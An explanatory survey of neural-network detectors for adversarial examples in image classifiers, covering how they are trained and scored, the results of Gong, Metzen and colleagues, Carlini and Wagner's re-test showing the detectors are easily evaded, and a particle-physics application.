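# Neural-network detectors of adversarial examples: binary classifiers, extra output classes and LSTMs over intermediate features

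## Adversarial examples and how a detector is trained and scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered copy a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) also lists attacks on speech recognition, face recognition, malware detection and the reading of road signs.

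A defender can try to harden the classifier so that it still labels the altered panda correctly. According to Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, this has proved very difficult, which is one reason some researchers turned to the more modest goal of flagging the inputs that fool the classifier. A flag is useful if the system has a safe fallback. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* that a semi-autonomous machine could switch off its autonomy and call for a person, or that a face-recognition system could ask for a human check.

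Many of these detectors are themselves neural networks, trained on examples of attacks. An attacker may therefore be able to fool the detector with a small change to the input, the same way they fooled the original network.

### The classifier and the attacks on it

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns one of N classes. A neural network computes this function in a chain of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. The values that appear along the way are the network's intermediate features. The last layer produces N numbers, z₁ to z_N, one for each class. These are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

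softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. The classifier that a detector protects is called the target network.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss J, a number that grows as the network's probabilities move away from the correct labels. It uses the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Most attacks start from this input gradient.

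*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three measures that the literature uses for how much an input has been altered. Here, x is a clean input and x′ is an altered copy, both with pixel values between 0 and 1.

- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one: square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the root.
- The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.
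- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.

These measures can give very different values for the same change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 0.55, while switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the three matches human perception.

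Given a clean input x that the target network classifies correctly, x′ is an adversarial example if the network gives it a wrong label and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation size. The units of ε vary between papers. Metzen and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255, so their ε of 1 is about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With 3,072 inputs, an m of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the sum moves by about 3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since its expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero. An adversarial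 perturbation is therefore far from random, and a trained detector can work only if there is some such regularity to learn.

The detector papers draw on a small stock of attacks, both for training and for testing.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

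Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With an ε of 0.25, one of their networks had an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

The *iterative version*, also called the basic iterative method (BIM), takes several smaller steps and keeps the result within ε of the original input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but starts from a random point near the input.

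The *Jacobian-based saliency map attack* (JSMA) changes few pixels but may change them by a lot. It selects the pixels step by step, based on how strongly changing each one moves the network's output towards a chosen wrong class.

*DeepFool* treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the network's predicted label changes.

The *Carlini-Wagner attacks* search for adversarial examples by optimising an objective with one term for the distance from the original input and another for how far the wrong class's score exceeds the others. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports that these attacks find smaller perturbations than earlier ones, and attributes part of their success to measuring the difference in scores with logits instead of softmax probabilities.

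FGSM and its iterative versions perturb the input within a fixed bound ε, whereas DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Smaller perturbations are generally harder to detect, so a detection rate means little without the name of the attack and the perturbation size.

### The training recipe

The detectors that several groups published in 2017 share a recipe. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) number its steps in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, and Metzen and colleagues follow nearly the same ones:

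1. Train the target network on the clean training data, as usual.
2. Attack that network with every training input in turn, which yields one attacked copy for each clean original.
3. Label the originals 0 and the copies 1, and put them together.
4. Train the detector to predict these labels.

Step 3 produces the augmented training set, which has twice as many items as the clean data. Half are clean and half are attacked. Step 4 does not use the original labels (panda, gibbon, the digit 7).

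The detector's output is a detection score p between 0 and 1, which its designers read as the probability that the input is adversarial. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the n items of the augmented set:

L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ [ yᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of item i and pᵢ is its detection score. One of the two terms is zero for each item. For an attacked copy (y = 1), the loss is −log p, which is about 0.11 if the score is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. For a clean input (y = 0), the loss is −log(1 − p), so scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give the same three values. A confident mistake therefore adds far more to the loss than a score of 0.5, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every item.

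Step 2 takes the most computing time, which is why FGSM is so common in training sets even though it is a weak attack. FGSM needs only one backpropagation step per image, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that this suits any task requiring many adversarial examples.

Researchers differ on what to do with failed attacks. Metzen and colleagues generate a perturbed copy of every training image. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) includes a copy in the adversarial set only if the target network classified the original correctly and misclassifies the copy. The second choice fits the definition of an adversarial example better, but a failed attack still perturbs the image, and a defender might well want to detect the attempt.

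Adversarial training, an older method, uses the same attacked copies but keeps each copy's true class label and trains the target network itself on them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Detector training instead labels each copy as altered, so the network has to recognize only that the image was altered, not what it shows.

The loss covers only clean data and the attacks the defender included, so it does not reward the detector for flagging any others. If the detector does catch an unfamiliar attack, it is because the new perturbations happen to resemble those in its training data. Researchers can only find out whether a detector generalizes this way by testing it on other attacks, and the results are sometimes poor.

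### Three places for a detector

A detector can be applied to the input or the intermediate features, or built into the output layer. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) cover all three in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

A detector that works on the input is a separate network that reads the same pixels as the target network. Gong and colleagues built theirs this way. The defender needs the target network to make the adversarial examples for training, but after training the two networks run independently. The detector has to learn its own features from scratch.

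A detector that works on intermediate features is a smaller network that branches off the target network at a layer the designer chooses and takes that layer's values as input. Metzen and colleagues freeze the target network's weights before training the branch, so the target network's predictions on clean data don't change. Other designs take values from several layers and use how an input's representation changes from one layer to the next.

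Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, add an extra class, numbered N + 1, to the target network's output layer and train the network to put adversarial inputs there. The detection score is the softmax probability of that class, and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy over N + 1 classes, of which the binary formula is the two-class case. This avoids the need for a second network, but the defender has to retrain the target network, which may change its accuracy on clean inputs.

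### What the attacker knows

Attackers can have two kinds of knowledge, which are easily confused. The first is knowledge of the target network. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. This difference matters less than it seems, because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker without access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the target.

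The second kind concerns the detector, and Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of it.

- An *unaware attacker* attacks the target network without knowing that a detector exists. Metzen and colleagues call this a static adversary.
- A *partly informed attacker* knows what type of detector is in use and what features it reads, but has neither its architecture nor its training data, and has to estimate how it behaves.
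- An *aware attacker* knows the detector and its parameters, and looks for an input that gets a wrong label from the target network and a low detection score at the same time. Metzen and colleagues call this a dynamic adversary, and they also train a detector against one.

The unaware attacker is the easy case because the test attacks come from the same procedure as the training attacks. Some papers state this assumption explicitly, as *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* does for its supervised detector, while in others it is only implicit in the experiments.

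Metzen and colleagues argue that an aware attacker is a strong assumption, because a system often has to show its user the classifier's answer but can keep the detection score internal. That is a fair point about any one system, but a defence should not depend on secrecy, and Grosse and colleagues take the usual view in security research that a defence must face the strongest adversary. In practice, detectors also do much worse against aware attackers. In their summary table, Aldahdooh and colleagues give several detectors trained on attacks the top grade for detection rate, 90 to 100% in the original papers, but note that later work circumvented them. A result against an unaware attacker is best read as an upper bound on a detector's performance. Performance against an aware attacker is also limited in principle, because a theorem by Florian Tramèr ties what a detector can achieve to what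 a robust classifier could.

### Scores, and what they leave out

The defender picks a threshold and flags every input whose detection score is above it. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks in the true positive rate, leaving out altered inputs that the target network still classified correctly.

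The false positive rate also depends on which clean inputs the researchers use. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a particle physics detector trained only on simulated data, both clean and attacked. On real recorded events, the detector passed around 80% at thresholds above 0.8, the strict end of the range. That is a respectable result for a kind of data absent from its training, but it means the detector rejected roughly one in five real events that nobody had attacked.

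Many papers condense the two rates into one number. The simplest is accuracy on a balanced test set, which Metzen and colleagues call detectability: take the clean test inputs, add one attacked copy of each, shuffle, and count the correct decisions. On such a set

accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

A detector that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random scores 0.5, so 0.5 is chance level. The average hides how errors are split between attacks and clean inputs. An accuracy of 0.80 may come from a detector that catches 61% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, or from one that catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 39% of clean inputs, which is too many for almost any deployment.

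The other common measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies over its whole range. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it is less helpful to someone using one. For example, a detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.99, but it would catch nothing for an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand clean inputs.

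Operators often do need false positive rates that low, because outside the laboratory attacks are rare. Suppose that a detector has a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 98.5%. Suppose also that one input in 10,000 is an attack. Then a million inputs divide as follows:

| | Attacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 9,999 | 10,097 |
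| Passed | 2 | 989,901 | 989,903 |
| All inputs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,097 alarms, 98 are real. That is just under 1%. On the balanced test set 99% of the same detector's alarms would have been real, and nothing about the detector has changed in between. In general, if r is the share of attacks among all inputs, then

share of alarms that are real = (TPR × r) / (TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r))

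where TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates. Catching the last 2% of attacks would barely help, since 100 real alarms out of 10,099 is still about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would bring the share of real alarms to about half.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the rate of attacks varies over time. During a campaign in which one input in a hundred is an attack, about half of this detector's alarms would be real. The harm from a false alarm also varies. One that triggers a second automatic check does almost none, but one that makes a car hand control back to its driver may cause an accident.

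Few experiments use enough test images to measure a false positive rate of 0.01%. CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs on which researchers test most of these detectors, has 10,000 clean test images, so a rate of 0.01% corresponds to a single image. Metzen and colleagues had a test set of 500 images for their experiment on larger photographs.

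## A separate binary classifier on the input: Gong, Wang and Ku

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a second network that takes the same image as the target network and classifies it as altered or unaltered. Gong and colleagues did this in 2017, using the four-step recipe described earlier and leaving the target network unchanged.

The detector filters inputs before they reach the target network. Gong and colleagues see this as its advantage over adversarial training, because the defender can add the filter to a system already in service without making assumptions about the network behind it. That is true once the detector is running, but all the attacked copies used to train it come from the gradients of one particular target network. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the detector still works after the defender replaces that network.

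They say little about the detector itself. They do not list the layers of either network, so their results give no idea of how large a detector has to be. Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. For the main experiment they used FGSM and a close relative, the target class gradient sign method (TGSM), which takes the same kind of single step but moves the image towards a chosen wrong class. The accuracies on test images were as follows:

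| Dataset | Target network, clean | Target network, attacked | Detector, clean | Detector, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 93.8% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |

The attacks severely reduced the target network's accuracy, but the detector caught nearly all the altered images. On SVHN, the target network still classified about a quarter of the altered images correctly. The detector flagged these too, because its training images were labeled by whether they had been altered, not by whether they fooled the target network.

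The 99% for clean CIFAR-10 images is the only figure below 100% in the last two columns. In a second experiment on the same dataset, Gong and colleagues report 99.96%, perhaps because they trained the detector again. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, going from 99% to 99.96% would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 1% to about 20%.

### The second-round test

Gong and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could fool the detector itself by attacking it with the same one-step methods. They started from both the clean test images and the copies they had already attacked once. An attack counted as successful only if the resulting image passed the detector and still fooled the target network.

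After the second perturbation, the detector still flagged 100% of the attacked copies on all three datasets. Gong and colleagues concluded that the detector was robust to a second-round attack and that adversarial examples are difficult to disguise.

By contrast, the detector passed almost none of the clean images once they were perturbed (0% on MNIST, 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on SVHN). Gong and colleagues call this a high rate of false negatives, although a clean image flagged as adversarial is usually called a false positive. They did not consider it a problem, because the detector is meant to block adversarial images.

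The same kind of attack never moved an image from "adversarial" to "clean", but it nearly always moved one from "clean" to "adversarial". This is probably because a one-step attack leaves the trace that the detector was trained to find. The attack shifts nearly every pixel up or down by the same amount, and the detector was trained on tens of thousands of attacked images with such a shift. A second shift, meant to hide the first, adds more of the same trace. If this is right, the test shows that a second FGSM attack is a poor way to hide the first, but it tells us very little about attackers who use other methods.

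The result on clean images also deserves more attention than it got. Anyone able to make small changes to legitimate inputs could get nearly all of them rejected, and for some systems that would be as damaging as a wrong label, even if the detector was arguably right to flag images that someone had altered.

### Other perturbation sizes and other attacks

Gong and colleagues were more critical of the detector's ability to generalize. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM copies at an ε of 0.03, which is about 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, and then tested it on copies with larger and smaller perturbations.

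| ε of the test attack | Clean images passed | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.03 (as in training) | 99.96% | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.30% |

When the perturbations were a third of the size used in training, the detector missed 997 of every 1,000 attacked images. Gong, Wang and Ku report similar results on MNIST and SVHN. They add that in all their experiments, accuracy on attacked images was near either 1 or 0.

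The linear argument from the previous section roughly explains why the drop is so sharp. The shift in a unit's weighted sum is proportional to ε. In the example with 3,072 inputs, an ε of 0.01 moved the sum by about 3, so 0.03 would move it by 9 and 0.3 by 92. A unit that responds to any shift above 6 would detect the two larger perturbations and miss the smallest, and training at 0.03 does not push that threshold any lower. A real detector has many layers and is more complicated, but the results in the table are what one would expect from something like a threshold on the strength of a fixed kind of pattern.

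Gong and colleagues say that the linear argument explains this result well. But they end the paper by saying that the linear hypothesis "intuitively" does not seem right to them, and they leave the cause of adversarial examples to future work.

Gong and colleagues conclude that training on attacks with a small ε in effect covers those with a larger one. Other researchers had met the same problem in adversarial training and had mixed several perturbation sizes in the training data. If Gong and colleagues are right, the defender mainly needs the smallest size that matters. That size cannot be below about 0.004, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record in any value. It is also unclear how much harm the missed attacks would have done. The paper does not report how often the target network was wrong at an ε of 0.01, and missing an attack does little harm if the attack fails to change the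 label.

Changing the attack caused similar problems. A detector trained on FGSM examples was over 99% accurate on FGSM but did poorly on JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a lot, and a detector trained on JSMA did poorly on FGSM. Training on a mixture of the two gave over 99% accuracy on both. However, a detector trained on either FGSM or TGSM worked on the other. This is unsurprising because both attacks take one step of fixed size and differ only in the class used to compute the gradient.

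Gong and colleagues compare the gap between FGSM and JSMA to the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A network trained only on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles does poorly on SVHN's house numbers, but a network trained on both datasets does well on both. Their paper is titled "Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins" because clean and attacked images look alike to a person but are different datasets to a network, and each family of attacks produces its own dataset.

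Mixed training helps only a defender who can list the attacks in advance, and Gong and colleagues doubt that such a list could be complete. They moved single images partly in the FGSM direction and partly in a random direction at right angles to it, then mapped which of the resulting points a network misclassified before and after adversarial training. Training corrected points mostly along the FGSM direction, and the network still misclassified many others. They ran this test on a classifier, not a detector, but they report that detectors and a third defence, defensive distillation, have the same limitation as adversarial training.

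### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran a much harder test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They re-tested all ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed detectors, under the same conditions. Three of the ten were trained networks: Gong and colleagues' classifier, Metzen and colleagues' branch network, and Grosse and colleagues' extra class. The rest relied on statistical tests, principal component analysis (which re-expresses images along their main directions of variation), or blurring or randomizing.

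Their target network for MNIST classified 99.4% of clean images correctly. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet, a deep image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, which reached 91.5%. They attacked these networks with the L2 version of their own method, always aiming for a chosen wrong label. They consider FGSM and JSMA too weak for judging a defence, and note that the inventors of FGSM meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to produce high-quality attacks.

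Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker unaware of it, since a detector that fails this test will fail the others too. They then tested it against an attacker who knew about it. They considered a partly informed attacker worth testing only when a detector had stopped the unaware attacker but not the aware one. They gave this attacker a stand-in detector, trained the same way on different data, and checked whether images that fooled the stand-in also fooled the real detector.

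An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, so success rates alone would not distinguish the detectors well. Carlini and Wagner therefore also measured the mean L2 distance between the original images and the adversarial examples. A useful detector should force the attacker to make larger changes, ideally large enough for a person to notice.

They re-implemented Gong's detector and confirmed that it catches FGSM and JSMA with nearly 100% accuracy. They then trained it on examples from their own stronger attack. On MNIST it detected 98% of new examples from an attacker who did not know about the detector, so the architecture can learn to recognize a strong attack if the defender includes it in training. It also handled a modest change of attack. When trained on attacks that aimed for any wrong label, it still caught attacks that aimed for a particular one.

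The same approach performed poorly on CIFAR-10. To catch 70% of the attacks, the defender had to accept a false positive rate of 40%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 5,700 would be real. Even during a campaign in which one input in 100 is an attack, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

Gong and colleagues list CIFAR-10 in their main results, with 99% on clean images and 100% on attacked ones, so Carlini and Wagner are too generous when they add that the detector's designers never claimed robustness on CIFAR. The difference in attack explains most of the gap between those figures and the 40% false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner did have to build their own version of the detector, and someone with the original layers and settings might have done somewhat better, but it is hard to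 believe that this would close such a large gap.

While examining a different detector, Carlini and Wagner found one reason that MNIST is so much easier. Its digits sit in the middle of the image, and the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks make some of them slightly positive, which anything that reads the pixels can detect. Photographs have no such blank border. Carlini and Wagner did not check whether Gong's detector relied on this difference, but training a network to find any difference between clean and attacked digits would favour using it. They advise researchers never to evaluate a defence on MNIST alone.

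The aware attacker fooled the target network and the detector together on every attempt. On MNIST the mean L2 distance of these examples was 2.31, about 13% more than the 2.05 needed without a detector. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, that is a change of 0.083 per pixel instead of 0.073, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the detector added less than 5% to the distance. For the partly informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner give figures only for Grosse's extra class, but they say the results for Gong's detector were identical, so keeping the detector's parameters secret would have helped very little.

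These results contradict the second-round test, in which nobody managed to disguise a single image. The detector had the same design in both tests, but Gong and colleagues had attacked it with one-step methods, whereas Carlini and Wagner used a strong iterative attack that took both networks into account. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious way to attack a detector often makes it look significantly more robust than it is. Their own first attack on one of the other detectors failed, but their second succeeded.

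They found neural-network detectors to be the least effective of all. They reason that an adversarial example that can fool one network can plausibly fool two. The detector had learned to recognize the traces that known attacks leave when they don't try to hide them, and an attacker who does try can find a different perturbation of nearly the same size. One possible response is to train the detector against attacks on itself, as Yin does in *GAT* with one binary detector for each class.

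### A detector for simulated particle collisions

The design is still used where nobody is trying to evade it, as in particle physics. Researchers there train classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. They check a simulation by comparing the distribution of each feature, and the correlations between pairs of features, with real data. *Shapes are not enough* introduces *CONSERVAttack*, which alters simulated events so that the classifier misclassifies them while those distributions and correlations stay almost the same. The attack is meant to estimate the worst damage that an unnoticed error in the simulation could do.

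In one task, the classifier uses 30 numbers per event to separate events with a Higgs boson from background events. In the other, it uses 87 numbers describing a jet, a spray of particles, to decide whether the jet came from a pair of top quarks or a pair of W bosons. The physicists cite Metzen and colleagues for the idea of a detector, but their own detector is arranged like Gong's. It reads the event's features directly and has no connection to the classifier. The detector is small, with hidden layers of 300, 102, 12 and 6 units, the same sizes as the classifier's, followed by a single output.

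The physicists trained the classifier ten times from different random starting weights and attacked each of the ten networks. They then tested each detector on the attacks made against the other nine networks. This partly answers the question Gong and colleagues left open, since a detector trained on attacks against one network had to recognize attacks against others with the same layers but different weights.

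On the Higgs task, attacks fooled an undefended classifier on about 70% of events. Adversarial training reduced this to about 20% on average, and the detector, which removes the events it flags, reduced it to 5 to 8%. The detector also worked well against a stricter version of the attack that preserves non-linear relations between features. However, it needed plenty of data, and performed noticeably worse when the physicists limited its training set to 2,500 attacked events and 2,500 clean ones.

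A toy example in the same paper shows what limits such a detector. Each event has just two features, so it can be plotted as a point. The signal events form a blob in the centre, the background events form a ring around it, and the attack moves background events into the centre. The detector caught only 57% of the attacked events and wrongly flagged 21% of the clean ones. An attacked background event in the middle of the blob looks just like a clean signal event, so the detector cannot flag one without flagging the other. With 30 or 87 features, an altered event can differ from clean ones in many more ways, and the physicists attribute the better results on the real tasks to this.

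They also looked closely at the false alarms, to find out whether these were random. If each of ten detectors wrongly flags a clean event with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of events that exactly k detectors flag is

E_k = N · C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where N is the number of clean events and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k detectors out of ten. If p were 5%, for example, about 105 events in 10,000 would get exactly three false alarms and about 10 would get four. On the jet task, significantly more events than the formula predicts had two, three or four false alarms. The physicists conclude that some clean events consistently look adversarial, and suggest that these may share structure with real adversarial examples.

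The first part of that conclusion is sound, but the test does not establish the second. The formula assumes that every clean event is equally likely to set off a false alarm. Some inputs are harder than others for almost any classifier, and this alone would produce more repeated mistakes than the formula predicts. Either way, an operator cannot remove all the false alarms by training several detectors and taking a vote, because the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

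For the last test, the physicists used real collisions recorded in 2012 by CMS, one of the large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. At strict thresholds, the detector rejected about one in five of these events. On average, it rejected nearly the same share of clean simulated events, so the false alarms come mostly from the strict thresholds, and switching from simulated to real events added few. Results varied more between training runs on real events than on simulated ones.

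The physicists infer that the detector does not generally classify real events as adversarial, so a resemblance to adversarial examples cannot be the only reason why classifiers trained on simulations do worse on real data. They do not claim that every real event behaves like a simulated one, because the detector did flag some. Their test included no attacked real events, so it measures the false positive rate on real data but not the share of attacks that the detector would catch there.

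They also did not try an attack aimed at the detector, which is reasonable in physics because an error in a simulation does not adapt to the detector. However, the physicists propose that no extra uncertainty is needed for hidden errors of this kind if the detector flags about the same share of real events as of simulated ones and misses few attacks. That reasoning works only if a real error in the simulation would resemble the perturbations in the detector's training set, and Gong's results with FGSM and JSMA give some reason to doubt that it would.

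## A detector attached to a middle layer: Metzen and colleagues

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence built a branch network that takes as input the features the target network has already computed, whereas Gong's detector has to learn its own features from raw pixels.

### The target network and its branch

For CIFAR-10, the target network was a 32-layer ResNet. It starts with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image and produces a grid of values, called a feature map, for each filter. Three groups of five residual blocks follow. Each block has two convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The final layers average each feature map into one number and turn these numbers into ten logits. The feature maps keep the image's full resolution, 32 by 32, through the end of the first group. The network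 then halves the resolution twice, to 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8.

Metzen and colleagues trained this network on 45,000 images and used another 5,000 to pick the best version, which classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They then froze its weights and added the detector.

The detector is also a convolutional network. It uses batch normalization, which rescales values within each batch of training images, and rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. It has up to two max-pooling layers, which shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. A detector that branches off after the second group of blocks has one pooling layer, and a detector after the third group has none, because the target network has already shrunk the grid.

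The augmented training set held 45,000 clean images and one attacked copy of each. Metzen and colleagues trained the detector for 20 epochs, or passes through this set, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam computes the step for each weight from running averages of its past gradients and squared gradients. At each step, it keeps a fraction β₁ of the old gradient average and a fraction β₂ of the old squared-gradient average. Here β₂ was 0.999 and β₁ was 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9, so Adam averaged gradients over roughly the last 100 steps instead of the last 10.

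### Results on CIFAR-10

Metzen and colleagues trained separate detectors for different attacks and perturbation sizes. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method with ten steps, a new variant of that method that limits the L2 distance, and L2 and L∞ versions of DeepFool. On a scale from 0 to 255, ε ranged from 1 to 4 for the L∞ attacks and from 20 to 80 for the L2 attacks. An L2 distance of 80, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, changes each value by only about 1.4 on this scale.

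The detector's accuracy on a balanced test set was above 80% for every attack that cut the target network's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. The most damaging attacks in these experiments were therefore easier to detect. FGSM was generally the weakest attack because it was easy to detect relative to the damage it did, and DeepFool was among the strongest. The L2 attacks were slightly stronger than their L∞ counterparts.

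These results were surprisingly good for changes that nobody could see, as Metzen and colleagues say, but they are less impressive for a working system. If a detector with 80% accuracy had equal error rates on clean and attacked images, it would raise a false alarm on one clean image in five.

### Which layer to read

The detector worked best on FGSM and the iterative attacks when it was attached to a middle layer where the feature maps still had full resolution. Metzen and colleagues explain this as a compromise, since by that layer the target network has extracted features more abstract than pixels but still retains spatial detail. That makes sense for perturbations that form a fine pattern across the whole image, because reducing the resolution could blur the pattern.

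For DeepFool, the detector worked best at the last position, after all the residual blocks. Metzen and colleagues do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted label changes, which leaves the image just across a class boundary with two classes nearly tied. The features at this position determine the logits, so a detector trained on them could learn to recognize a near-tie. FGSM and the iterative method do not stop at the boundary and often push the image well past it.

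This explanation also fits their finding that, on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalize well to other attacks, as one would expect if the detectors had learned to detect near-ties. But no experiment tested the explanation directly, and a detector that relied on near-ties would also tend to flag clean images for which the target network's top class scores are close.

### Larger photographs

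Metzen and colleagues then tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to see whether it worked on larger images and a different network. They chose ten classes at random, including palace, bee, dugong and stone wall. Using only ten classes reduced the computation needed to generate attacks and avoided very similar classes, which would have made attacks too easy. They used 10,000 images for training and 500 for testing.

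The target network was VGG16, an image classifier without shortcut connections. The detector branched off after the fourth of its five pooling layers, a position chosen from preliminary experiments. By that point VGG16 has shrunk the grid by a factor of 16 in each direction, so the ResNet rule about keeping full resolution does not apply here. Designers seem to have to find the best layer for each network by trial.

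This detector had five convolutional layers, each with 3-by-3 filters and 196 feature maps, and a max-pooling layer after the first. A 1-by-1 convolution, an average over all positions and a softmax then produced the output. Metzen and colleagues write that the 1-by-1 convolution maps onto the ten classes, which is probably a mistake, since a detector has only two. They trained the detector for 500 epochs and did not tune its design.

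The detector's accuracy was 85% or more for every attack except the iterative L2 attack at an ε of 400, the smallest of the three sizes they tried, where it did no better than chance. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a standard 224-by-224 colour image, changes each colour value by about one step out of 255.

A detector trained on the same attack at an ε of 1,200 recognized the smaller perturbations with 78% accuracy, so this perturbation was not too faint to detect. The failure came from the training procedure, and Metzen and colleagues suggest that the optimizer got stuck in a poor solution. Chance-level accuracy may therefore be due more to how a detector was trained than to the attack.

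### Transfer between attacks

Apart from that case, detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones but not vice versa, as Gong and colleagues also found.

The detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. The table gives their accuracy on the ten ImageNet classes. The iterative attacks used ε = 2 for L∞ and ε = 800 for L2.

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
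|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative L∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool L∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on FGSM was almost as good on the iterative L∞ attack, which is similar, but only 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool. The detector trained on that version of DeepFool was 84% accurate on FGSM, and both DeepFool detectors were at least 81% accurate on every attack tested. With 500 test images and an adversarial copy of each, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so only the large differences in the table are reliable.

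Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. Their CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. Detectors trained on the iterative attacks did well on FGSM, but detectors trained on FGSM did not do well on the iterative attacks, which fits the conclusion. However, detectors trained on the iterative attacks also did relatively well on DeepFool, the stronger attack, while detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on every other attack.

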